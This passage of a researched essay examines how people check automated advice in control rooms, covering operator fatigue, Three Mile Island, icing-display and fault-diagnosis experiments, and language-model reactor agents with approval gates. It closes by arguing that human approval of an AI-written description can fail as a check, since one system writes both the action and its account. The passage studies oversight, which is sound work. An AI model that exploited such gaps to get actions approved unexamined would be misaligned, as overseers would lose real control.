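The 5 a.m. group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, this group also took more diagnostic steps than it had for the preceding correct one, while the 5 p.m. group did not. This fits the compensation account, although the difference between the two groups' changes fell just short of statistical significance.

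The extra steps did not clearly lead to better answers. When the aid was wrong, an average of 17 percent of the repairs people ordered were correct, compared with 89 percent when it was right. The time of day made no significant difference. These participants had spent only 30 to 40 minutes learning the plant, while the German students had spent four hours. They could therefore have opened the right readings without knowing what they meant.

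Suppose an alert operator properly opens the readings for 92 percent of wrong proposals and recognizes the error in 90 percent of those checks. They catch 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83 percent of the errors. A tired operator who opens the readings for 97 percent catches more only if they recognize the error in more than about 85 percent of their checks. If fatigue makes them misread or misunderstand one more gauge in twenty, they lose the benefit of checking more often. The German students showed no sign of such a loss, but it could occur in a plant that is harder to understand.

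In another part of the study, 47 people did four tasks at once, including tracking a target with a joystick and watching for indicator lights. They detected 85 percent of the red lights at 5 p.m. but 64 percent at 5 a.m., and the drop appeared only when the tracking was hardest. Performance did not drop on most of the other measures, and one poor result among many calls for some caution. But participants in earlier work had rated this kind of monitoring as boring and unimportant, and people with little effort to spare would be expected to neglect such a task.

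The simulated plant had a prominent alarm for every fault, while a red light in the corner of a busy screen is easier to miss. Compensating for fatigue seems to help most with commission errors, because a proposal on the screen gives the tired person something to concentrate on. It protects much less against omission errors.

### Controllers who sleep three hours

Many American air traffic controllers work a schedule they call the "rattler", with two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and one midnight shift in four days. The midnight shift starts on the same day that the last morning shift ends. The panel advising the FAA found that 69 percent of midnight shifts in January 2024 began this way.

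In three studies that the panel cites, from 1995 to 2012, controllers averaged between 2.4 and 3.5 hours of sleep before the midnight shift. In the 2012 NASA study, they also slept only 5.4 hours before early morning shifts. So a controller often arrives for the midnight shift after one short night and a shorter nap, and repeats this pattern the next week.

The effects of short nights accumulate, and people judge them poorly. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, limited healthy adults to four or six hours in bed for two weeks. By the end, their performance had fallen as far as that of people who had gone one or two nights without any sleep, but their reported sleepiness had risen only slightly after the first few days. This is a serious problem for the compensation account, because the students in Berlin could make an extra effort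 because they felt dreadful, whereas a controller who has noticed no change for months may see no need to.

In the 2012 NASA study, 61 percent of controllers said they had caught themselves about to doze off on duty in the past year. Eighteen percent reported an operational event in that year, and just over half of that group thought fatigue had contributed. These are self-reports, and people may blame fatigue for errors they would have made anyway. The data on schedules and sleep are stronger evidence.

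Night work also tends to remove the prompts that keep a tired person involved. Managers staff for light traffic, so one controller may cover several positions in a dark, quiet room. The panel warns that too little work can unmask sleepiness that a busy person would not notice, and that more automation could make this worse. A tired controller may cope well with a proposal to judge every few minutes, but after an hour without one may be asleep when the next arrives.

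Procedures sometimes let controllers skip a check when it is most needed. A controller who receives an aircraft from a neighbouring block of airspace normally acknowledges the handover electronically. Between midnight and 5 a.m., a controller working alone in rising traffic may suspend these acknowledgements. This saves some work but removes a chance for either controller to notice that the other has missed something.

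### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 24 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A week later, although no accident had occurred, the commission responded by ordering the one reactor then running to shut down within 36 hours.

According to the initial findings in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), operators and shift supervisors had periodically slept or been otherwise inattentive on duty over at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Their managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators once dozed at the same time.

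Confirmation gates and two-person rules don't work when nearly everyone in the control room is asleep. An automatic system would still have shut the reactor down if a measurement crossed its limit, and an alarm might have woken somebody. But someone has to be watching to notice the slow trend that precedes an alarm, such as a tank losing five gallons a minute. An operator who wakes to an alarm and finds a diagnosis already on the screen will also have trouble judging it, because they don't know what the plant was doing ten minutes earlier.

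Fatigue was only part of the problem. NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* also describes operators playing video games, reading material unrelated to the job and leaving the control room area unattended, so some were inattentive even while awake. Boredom and slack management probably did as much harm as the night shift, and each would have made the others worse, because a crew with nothing to do and nobody to object has little reason to stay awake.

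The commission treated the matter mainly as misconduct, calling sleep on duty "a total disregard for performing licensed duties". It proposed fining the company $1.25 million, more than the $900,000 it had charged Toledo Edison over the loss of cooling water at Davis-Besse. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reports that it also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, the first it had ever sought from individuals. The company's own remedies paid more attention to the physical causes of sleepiness, and included a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The commission allowed the plant to restart two years after the shutdown.

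### What limits on working hours can secure

According to the NRC (2011), its clear and enforceable rules on worker fatigue date from 2008, two decades after Peach Bottom. Under 10 CFR Part 26, a reactor operator may normally work no more than 16 hours in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 hours, and 72 in any seven days. Operators must have at least 10 hours off between shifts, or 8 when a crew is changing its shift pattern, and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. The plant must also either give them a minimum number of days off or keep their average week to no more than 54 hours.

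14 CFR Part 117 limits the working hours of airline pilots on passenger flights. Two pilots without a relief crew may fly for up to 8 or 9 hours, depending on when they report for duty. Their maximum duty period is between 9 and 14 hours, depending on the start time and the number of flights. They must have 10 hours off before duty, including the opportunity for 8 hours of uninterrupted sleep, and 30 consecutive hours off each week.

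Part 117 accounts for the body clock by setting shorter duty limits at night, whereas the 16-hour limit in Part 26 is the same at any time of day. An operator who gets up at 8 a.m. and works 16 hours from noon finishes at 4 a.m., after 20 hours awake. The German students were in roughly the same state when they started their night session. The daily limit permits such a shift, though few operators would work one routinely.

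Hour limits prevent the worst cases if employers obey them. American air traffic controllers had limits in early 2024, but the panel advising the FAA found 442 shifts in ten weeks that began after less than 8 hours off, including 192 after less than 4. One controller worked all 70 days, which broke no rule. The panel cautioned that its data needed further verification, and it could not explain why these cases occurred.

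Over the same ten weeks, 99.6 percent of the midnight shifts that followed a day shift complied with the rule, beginning after at least 8 hours off. Controllers in the 2012 NASA study had the same 8-hour break but slept for only 3.25 hours of it. They had to travel home, eat, and try to sleep in the late afternoon or evening, when the body clock makes sleep difficult. A rule can guarantee time off, but how much of it a person sleeps depends on the hour of day, the length of the journey and whether there are children in the house.

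The FAA (2024) responded with a directive requiring 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift. It then agreed with the controllers' union on more rest between shifts. Twelve hours off is clearly better than eight, but a controller who finishes at 10 a.m. and returns at 10 p.m. still has to sleep in daylight and be at work when the body clock reaches its low point.

Nuclear fatigue rules may loosen slightly. In June 2026 the commission proposed an exception for events that force staff to stay on site. Plants could use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days instead of the normal hour limits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The proposal would also end plants' annual fatigue management reports to the commission, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The exception has a reasonable purpose, since a relief crew can't always reach a plant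 in a hurricane, but it would apply when the crew is already under strain and the plant is more likely than usual to need careful decisions. Ending the reports would save paperwork but make a gradual increase in waivers harder for outsiders to see.

Hour limits also do little about workload, and a well-rested controller doing two jobs can still miss a conflict. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to CNN's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report lists among the causes the degraded performance of controllers after the tower had combined two positions. The board also recommended time limits for controllers' supervisors. Skores and Muntean (2026) report in *‘Playing with fire’* that the board's chair again raised combined positions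 as a concern after a jet struck a fire engine at New York's LaGuardia airport shortly before midnight in March 2026. The FAA later found that two controllers had left an hour early that night, according to ABC7 Chicago's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). None of this establishes that a tired controller caused either collision.

No schedule can guarantee that controllers arrive rested, so the FAA also lets them declare themselves too tired to work and take leave or ask for other duties. The panel considered this one of the system's strengths but urged the agency to remove any risk of punishment for using it. Even without that risk, controllers have to recognise their own fatigue, which is difficult after weeks of short sleep. On a two-person midnight shift, they also have to be willing to leave a colleague to handle the traffic alone.

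## Indicators, status labels and computerised procedures

Even a well-rested operator who wants to check a proposed action can compare it only with what the panels show, and equipment has already processed most of that information. Crews were approving actions because a lamp was lit or a label read "closed" long before language models could write them summaries. Each layer of processing makes the display easier to use but also removes something an operator might have needed to notice.

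### From sensor value to recommended command

Suppose the collecting tank in the demineraliser example has three level sensors. The table shows each layer of processing, from their readings up to a proposed action.

| What the screen shows | What the operator gains | What the operator can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor values: 41, 41 and 35 percent | The measurements, including their disagreement | Which sensor is right |
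| Validated value: 41 percent | One number, protected against a single bad sensor | That one sensor disagreed |
| Status label: "drain valve closed" | The state of a component at a glance | Whether the label comes from the valve or from the command sent to it |
| Alarm: "tank level low" | Freedom to watch something else | How far the level is past the limit, and how fast it is moving |
| Diagnosis: "leak in demineraliser loop" | One cause that explains many readings | What else would explain them |
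| Recommended command: "open bypass, shut feed valve" | An action ready to approve | Which diagnosis and readings it depends on |

Validation is probably the layer that crews notice least. A common rule takes the middle of the three readings:

middle of (41, 41, 35) = 41.

If software discards the odd reading from three tank-level sensors, a crew that sees only the result can't tell whether all three sensors read 41 percent or only two did. Usually this does no harm, because the odd reading is the wrong one. But if the tank is at 35 percent and two sensors have stuck at 41, perhaps because they share a blocked pipe, the software discards the only correct reading.

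Later layers lose information in the same way. Many different plant states produce the same alarm or diagnosis, so an operator can't work out the readings from the output alone.

Real systems also skip layers. A recommended command may appear without a diagnosis, and a lamp may depend on only one electrical signal.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant raised the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit. A relief valve opened to lower it, as designed. The valve sits on top of the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that controls the circuit's pressure. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

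According to the Kemeny Commission's official inquiry, *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, a lamp in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close a valve. The valve had stuck open, but the operators relied on the lamp as a sign that it had shut, and the leak continued for more than two hours. Engineers had installed the lamp to help with this fault after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

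A lamp like this looks the same whether the valve has shut or stuck, so it provides no evidence of which has happened. It still looks reliable in ordinary use, because if the valve responds correctly to 99 commands in 100, the lamp is right 99 times in 100. A lamp connected to a switch on the valve would also be a derived indication, and the switch could fail, but the lamp's state would at least depend on the valve's position.

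Other readings could have exposed the leak, including the temperature of the discharge pipework, which escaping steam heats. But according to an account in NRC records, the pipework was already at 210 to 230°F before the accident began, because a neighbouring safety valve was leaking. The relief valve had also just opened as intended, which would have heated the pipework anyway.

A tolerated fault can make a good indicator much less informative, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the relief valve has stuck open, and a stuck valve makes the pipe hot 95 times in 100. If the pipe is hot only 5 times in 100 when the valve is shut, finding it hot should raise the crew's estimate to 50 percent. If an old leak makes the pipe hot 70 times in 100 even with the valve shut, the estimate should rise only to about 7 percent. The crew could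 have learned more from the pipe's exact temperature, provided that someone knew what temperature to expect with the valve open.

The pressure was falling, which pointed to a leak, but the water level in the pressuriser was rising, which seemed to point to too much water. The operators' training had taught them to keep that level within limits and to fear the system "going solid", or filling completely with water. Emergency pumps had started automatically, and the operators cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The level reading was probably correct, but it didn't measure how much water covered the reactor core, since steam forming elsewhere in the circuit can push water up into the pressuriser.

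The crew trusted a derived indication that was wrong, and they relied on a raw parameter to override an automatic system that was right. The second error did more damage. The Kemeny Commission found that the pumps would have prevented damage to the core even with the valve stuck open. Citing the accident only as a case of over-trusting machines leaves out the second error.

The crew also had little chance to compare the readings calmly. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments went off scale, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. The written procedure for a stuck relief valve didn't state that coolant would keep escaping until someone shut the block valve, a second valve on the same line.

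Other investigations blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission accepted that the operators could have kept the accident minor by leaving the cooling on, but thought this did not explain why they turned it down. The strongest evidence for its view is an incident at Davis-Besse in September 1977, eight years before the feedwater accident there. A relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because of the level. The reactor was at only 9 percent power and the crew shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious followed. When two crews at different plants misread the same pair of instruments in the same way, the instruments and the training are more likely explanations than the individuals. The reactor's manufacturer and the NRC both investigated the 1977 incident, but neither told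 other plants what the operators should have done.

### Telling pilots where the ice is, or what to do about it

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) used ice on aircraft to test how much difference it makes when a system recommends a command instead of only giving a diagnosis. An accident can't show this difference. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, or stop producing enough lift. Lowering the nose helps if the wing has stalled but can make a tailplane stall worse, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis may cause a crash.

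Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display recommending a response. The displays were right 70 percent of the time. Pilots with either display did better than unaided pilots when the information was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

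Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in a paper on the wider project that Sarter co-wrote, give the stall rates for the two displays combined.

| Information | Approaches ending in a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

If these rates applied to every approach, an aid that was right 70 percent of the time would produce a stall in

0.70 × 18 + 0.30 × 89 = 39 percent

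of them, compared with 30 percent for pilots with no aid. By the same arithmetic, the aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time just to break even. Even that may be too generous, because pilots with a more reliable aid would probably check it less, and a wrong indication might then cause a stall even more often.

The pilots didn't look out of the window for ice, though 93 percent of the 386 airline pilots who replied to a survey for the same project said this was their main way of detecting it. Pilots often can't see the tailplane from the cockpit, and it is even harder to see at night. The remaining cue was the feel of the aircraft, which did contradict the wrong advice, as Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) point out in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

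Sarter and Schroeder preferred status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot who reads "tailplane ice" still has to work out what to do, and so has another chance to notice that the aircraft doesn't feel as if it has tailplane ice. Bragg and colleagues instead suggest commands for urgent problems, such as a stall, and status displays where a wrong action would be very serious or the pilot has more time. Their rule is sensible, but it gives no answer for the most important case, a problem that is both urgent and very serious to get wrong, such as a stall close to the ground.

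### Opening the readings and missing what they show

A status display protects people only if they compare it with other evidence. Manzey and colleagues recorded which evidence people opened in the simulated life-support plant from the Berlin experiment on sleep loss. Their first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. The first group diagnosed every fault unaided. The second had an aid that gave a diagnosis, the third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out those actions when the student confirmed the diagnosis.

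Students using any of the aids diagnosed nearly 100 percent of ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91 percent for those working unaided. The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough to identify the cause without an aid.

The students kept checking throughout the session. On average they opened 93.5 percent of the readings they needed to settle a diagnosis, and this hardly changed over time. They saved effort efficiently, by no longer looking at readings that were useful but not essential. Their checks were less complete when they were harder to do. Students completed 97.6 percent of the steps when two readings were enough, 93.1 percent when they needed three or four, and 91.1 percent when they also had to operate part of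 the plant and watch how it responded. Those whose aid would carry out the repair were the most likely to skip this last kind of test. They opened the readings but left out the action that would have distinguished two similar faults.

Incomplete checking explains only 7 of the 18 errors. The other 11 students followed the aid even though they had opened every reading that contradicted it. In the sleep-loss experiment, by contrast, the daytime students who followed the wrong diagnosis had left many of the necessary readings unopened.

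Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had before, while those who accepted it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the second group had looked at the readings without taking them in. The difference is suggestive, but a student who notices a conflict will naturally stop to study it, so the extra time may be a result of noticing the conflict rather than the cause.

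They ran a second experiment to find out, with 88 students and the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student filled in a questionnaire about what they had seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, six of them without opening everything they needed to check it. Four of the other five could not correctly report what the readings showed, and three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. The fifth knew about all the contradictory evidence but still accepted the diagnosis, and he couldn't clearly explain why. Of the 77 who rejected it, four failed to recall what they had checked.

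The wrong diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow. The three students may never have taken in the number, or they may have read it and then remembered it to fit the diagnosis, much as Mosier's pilots remembered signs of a fire that weren't there. A questionnaire given after the decision can't show which happened. Either way, the result supports Skitka's view that people rarely weigh contrary evidence and then dismiss it, but it undermines the idea that showing them the evidence is enough. Over the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice had opened everything they needed to check it, so a log of their clicks would have shown a complete verification.

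In the second experiment, students who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start followed a later wrong one less often than the others did (2 of 44, compared with 9 of 44). An exact test gives about a 5 percent probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large, so the result is promising but not conclusive. Among students who worked through the longer sessions, those who had seen the early failure also opened more of the necessary readings, on average 97 percent compared with 92 percent. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly as it continued to be right, but they kept checking just as thoroughly.

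The form of the aid made no clear difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis: six with a diagnosis alone, seven with a list of actions and five with the aid that acted on confirmation. This seems to contradict the icing experiment, where commands did more harm than status displays. However, with only 14 students per group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The tasks also differed. A student who accepted a diagnosis already knew which repair to order and had time to look it over. A pilot with a status display had to turn it into a control movement within seconds, and some may have caught the error during that extra step.

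### Procedures that evaluate their own steps

Nuclear operators do much of their checking by following a written procedure, and software can take over part of this as well. The simplest computerised procedure is a page on a screen. A more advanced one displays the current reading beside each step, so the operator doesn't have to look for it. The software can also compare the reading with the step's condition and mark the step as satisfied, or even carry out the action.

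When a computerised procedure marks a step as satisfied, it changes the operator's job considerably. An operator who reads "check that tank level is stable" on paper has to find the level and decide whether it is stable, whereas the computerised version shows them a tick. The tick is faster and prevents slips such as reading the wrong gauge or losing one's place. But it depends on a rule for what counts as "stable", which somebody wrote months or years earlier.

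Suppose the software marks a step as satisfied when the level changes by less than 1 percent in five minutes. If the collecting tank holds 4,000 gallons and loses 5 gallons a minute, it loses 25 gallons in that time, or about 0.6 percent, so the step is marked as satisfied. The same will happen at every later check, although the tank will reach the automatic shutdown level after losing 400 gallons, which takes 80 minutes. An operator looking at the trend line would see the level falling steadily.

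The rule also depends on its inputs. If software at Three Mile Island had evaluated the step "relief valve closed" from the same signal as the lamp, it would have marked the step as satisfied. A crew is likely to take that mark as evidence that the valve has closed, although the signal shows only that the valve was commanded to close.

A designer can reduce this risk by showing the reasoning with the result, for instance "satisfied: level down 0.6 percent in 5 minutes, limit 1 percent". The operator can then question the limit as well as the reading. This takes more space and more time to read, and judging by the students in Berlin, people can open a number without absorbing it. It is still better than a bare tick, which gives even an attentive operator no reasoning to check.

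### Experiments with guided procedures

Several experiments have found that more guidance improves performance. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task. Two of the more automated designs, called "consensual operation" and "high automation", gave the best overall results.

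A 2012 study by Hsieh and colleagues looked at an earlier step, choosing the right procedure for an abnormal event. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study's 32 graduate students made 25 percent fewer errors and took 25 percent less time to decide when software helped them choose. These gains are useful because a crew that opens the wrong procedure can lose a lot of time. But neither set of results separates right advice from wrong, and in the icing experiment that comparison showed that a helpful aid became harmful when its advice was wrong.

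Abbas and colleagues ran an experiment with 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had an AI system that detected faults and recommended procedures and settings suited to the state of the plant. The system improved their performance and reduced their workload. Its effect on their awareness of the situation is less clear, because the researchers report an increase in the paper's summary but warn in its introduction of a possible reduction, along with over-reliance on the system. Both could be true of different people or different measures, since a person can know exactly what to do next but have only a vague idea of what the plant is doing.

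*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment from the same research programme, with 92 volunteers in four groups. The first group had paper procedures and plain alarms, the second had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority, the third had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had on-screen procedures with AI guidance. The second group rated their procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups rated theirs. These ratings don't measure performance, and each person rated only the set-up they had used.

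*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) includes the researchers' notes on what people did, which are more revealing than the ratings. Many people with AI guidance preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they didn't have time to follow a procedure in full. That choice is understandable, but it means relying on the AI when there is least time to check it. Others tried to follow both the procedures and the AI, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI.

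People using the AI guidance were supposed to press a button to acknowledge each suggestion, but they frequently forgot to do so as they carried on with the task. A record of acknowledgements would therefore have been a poor guide to what they had decided. This differs from the usual worry about a confirmation gate, which is that people will press the button without thinking. The participants were mostly chemical engineering students with an hour's training, and licensed operators would presumably be more disciplined about acknowledging suggestions.

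### When the raw readings are wrong

Operators need more than the raw parameters. Sensors fail, and the pressuriser level at Three Mile Island misled the crew even though the sensor was probably working. Raw readings can also overwhelm people. Priority colours are a processed indication of which alarms are critical, and they helped in the formaldehyde plant. The group without them took longer to react than the other groups, opened more screens than necessary, and found the critical alarm by trial and error.

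Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, studied the hardest case, in which the indicators themselves are falsified. Two experienced operators, one acting as supervisor, worked in the full-scale control room simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. In some scenarios a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. In others, two valves that should have stayed shut opened gradually and let coolant into pipework too weak to hold its pressure. The crew faced each fault once with true readings and twice with false ones that made conditions look normal.

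The core had enough cooling in every scenario. The operators noticed that some indicators didn't respond as they should have to the crew's actions, and during one discussion they joked that it could be a cyber-attack. One scenario reminded them of Three Mile Island. This is encouraging because they were comparing several readings with each other and with what they had just done, which a single lamp doesn't allow.

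The evidence is very thin, however. Adams and colleagues call it a pilot study, and it had one crew of two, where a normal shift would have at least three. The automatic safety systems also acted in these scenarios, so the results can't be credited to the crew alone. The operators reported no significantly greater workload with false readings, but they had completed the versions with true readings first, while still learning the panels. Ratings from only two people were also unlikely to show a significant difference.

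The operators' explanation of their success complicates the case for diagnosis. They said that their job in an emergency is to follow the procedures and make the plant safe, and that diagnosis comes later. On the first day of scenarios they had tried to diagnose the faults, then decided that this wasn't how they would really work. A crew working this way depends less on a correct diagnosis, whether from a person or from software, but it still depends on the readings the procedure requires and on those readings having separate sources.

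An attacker can remove that separation. Adams and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software discovered in 2010 that took control of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility while the displays falsely showed normal operation. If one computer supplies every screen in the room, an operator can compare ten readings and find that they agree because they are all false in the same way. To discover this, the operator would need an analogue gauge with its own wiring, or a colleague in the plant to read the instrument in person.

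## Approving a description written by a language model

The two operators in the Idaho simulator could at least compare several readings, even when some were false. An operator who reads a language model's paragraph may have only that account of what is happening, and the software that wrote it may also have chosen the recommended action.

### A reactor agent that asks before it acts

Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute have built several language-model agents for a simulator of a small pressurised-water reactor. *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025) describes an early version that acted only when someone typed a command. Han and colleagues built a later agent that starts the exchange itself, in four stages.

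A detection server checks the simulator against fixed rules. The tests used two rules, which triggered an alert if a group of control rods dropped to 70 steps or below (80 is fully withdrawn) or if neutron power reached 100 percent. Each alert is a derived indication because it gives the rule, the signal, the current value and the limit.

A planner, which is a language model that can't operate anything, uses the alert to fill in a form. The form has fixed fields for a summary of the problem, the steps to take and their settings, the reason for each step, the checks to make afterwards, the risks and how to undo the change.

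The operator replies in ordinary language, and an approval router, also a language model, classifies the reply as approval, refusal or a question. A conditional approval, such as "go ahead once you've checked the rod position", fits none of these categories. The router is supposed to ask for clarification when a reply is unclear, but the published tests include no unclear replies. A button would limit what the operator could express, but the system would not have to interpret the response.

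A worker then issues the commands through a fixed list of software tools and reports the outcome. In one test, the experimenters raised neutron power to 102 percent. The agent proposed changing the reactor's control mode, leaving the rods on automatic and setting the power demand to about 90 percent. After approval, it reduced the power in steps.

Han and colleagues ran this scenario and a dropped-rod scenario ten times each. All 20 runs succeeded, and the agent never acted before approval. With only 20 runs, the true rate of acting before approval could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Repeating two scenarios also provides less evidence than running 20 different ones would.

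The bigger limitation is that the experimenters caused each fault themselves, so they knew what was wrong before they read the summary. Every proposal also deserved approval, so someone who approved everything without reading it would have scored 20 out of 20 too. The tests show that the confirmation gate blocks each proposal until a person approves it, but they don't measure how well that person checks.

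If the operator types a command, the plan skips the approval gate and goes straight to the worker. This is reasonable insofar as the operator has already decided what to do, but the model still has to interpret the command, and the operator can't approve its interpretation. The agent may also delay or miss a new alert while it is acting on an earlier one.

The paper's introduction describes the agent as rereading key signals after it acts, but according to the paper's list of limitations, no dedicated stage does this yet. A later design from the same institute adds partly rule-based gates between the plan and its execution (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System*).

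Han and colleagues eventually want one team to supervise several reactors, each with its own agent, and another program to rank competing alerts. If each reactor produced one proposal every half hour, a team with six reactors would get one every five minutes on average. The operators would have less time for each proposal and would know less about what each reactor had been doing before it. The researchers are also considering letting agents carry out low-risk actions automatically, which would leave operators more time for the remaining proposals.

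### Letting physics make the diagnosis

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system from Argonne, a US government laboratory, that divides the work differently. A tool called PRO-AID finds the fault using equations from physics, and the language model, GPT-4, only explains the result.

Heat passing between two streams of liquid sodium illustrates the method. If both streams flow at the same rate and no heat escapes, one should cool by about as much as the other warms. Suppose the hot stream cools from 300 to 220°C while the cold stream warms from 210 to 290°C. Both change by 80 degrees, so the residual, which is the difference between the two changes, is zero. If the thermometer at the hot stream's outlet reads 10 degrees too high, that stream seems to cool by only 70 degrees, and the residual becomes 10.

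When a residual moves away from zero, any sensor or component in its equation could be at fault. PRO-AID calculates several residuals from different combinations of measurements and identifies which fault would produce the observed pattern.

Staff at Argonne's sodium test loop added a false 10°C to the reading from thermocouple TC 117. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero and PRO-AID had identified the thermocouple as faulty. An intermediate program passed this result to GPT-4, which named the fault and listed the five residuals with the sensors each one depended on.

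This is much better than an unexplained diagnosis, but the list doesn't establish which sensor is faulty. A flow meter, FT 103, also appears in all five equations, so a fault in either the flow meter or the thermocouple would fit the list. A sixth residual, R4, which stayed at zero, probably distinguishes the two. Judging by the pattern of the others, R4 uses a calculated temperature in place of TC 117's reading, so a faulty flow meter would have disturbed it and a faulty TC 117 would not.

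GPT-4's explanation doesn't mention R4. When the researchers asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 answered that those faults would have triggered a different set of residuals, but didn't list them. An operator could still compare the two sensors by asking the system to analyse their recent trends, but would have to think of doing so.

### A gate that responds to the operator's workload

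A third design tries to estimate when the person is likely to make a mistake. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose a system for digital control rooms that links four main modules. The first maps written procedures onto the buttons and screens an operator would use. The second simulates the operator's attention and memory to predict how long the task will take. The third uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error in the current conditions. The fourth, the governance safety gate, combines these estimates into a single measure of risk.

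If the risk is low, the gate may let the software help with minor tasks such as finding the right screen. If the risk is high, the software may only suggest an action and explain the risk, and a person has to approve the action.

This is sensible as a limit on the software, but a high risk can mean that the operator is predicted to be overloaded or confused. The operator's judgement is then required when it is predicted to be least reliable. The approval keeps the operator in charge but does not improve the check. The error estimate can also take up to two and a half minutes, half the time in which a steam generator at Davis-Besse could boil dry, though the gas-cooled reactor in the simulation generally changes more slowly.

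Xiao and colleagues tested the predictions using recordings of graduate students carrying out shutdown procedures on a simulator. The paper gives the number of students as three in one place and six in another. Six is more likely, because each session lasted 20 to 40 minutes and the sessions produced about three hours of data in total. The researchers report that the predicted task times closely matched the recorded times. They did not test whether a person would reject a wrong suggestion.

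### Trials with people and use in working plants

That question has had little study in the nuclear industry. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory and concluded that researchers had not yet studied trust in language models in light of the unique risks of nuclear operations. They had begun experiments on whether colour-coding a model's output changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. They were extending the work to compare university students with laboratory employees, though neither group is a substitute for a licensed crew.

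Testing a language model also differs from testing the people who use it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) set out which tests can be automated and which need people, at each stage from preparing the data to monitoring the finished system. One of their examples is a small language model that finds and summarises documents in the NRC's public archive. The example is useful, but a user who doubts a summary can open the document, and the time spent checking does not affect a reactor.

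Document search is also the better-known use in working plants. The owner of Diablo Canyon, in California, announced a document search tool in 2024. PRO-AID has come closer to use in plant operations. Argonne National Laboratory reports that it has been used in human factors studies with plant operators on a full-scope simulator, and to monitor equipment with data from two American utilities, but does not say whether either use included the language-model explainer.

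In aviation, the closest established equivalent to these agents is probably the collision-avoidance advisory. It uses a small fixed vocabulary, such as "climb" or "descend", so pilots can train on every message they might hear, which is impossible when a language model writes the messages.

### The argument that approval is empty

A sceptic could argue that approving such a description does not check the action at all:

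1. Approval checks an action only if wrong proposals look different from right ones to the person approving them.
2. The system that chose the action also wrote the text.
3. An error in that system can therefore shape both the action and the text.
4. The operator reads only the text.

If all four premises hold, the description of a wrong action can look just like that of a right one. Even a conscientious operator then has no basis for rejecting the action.

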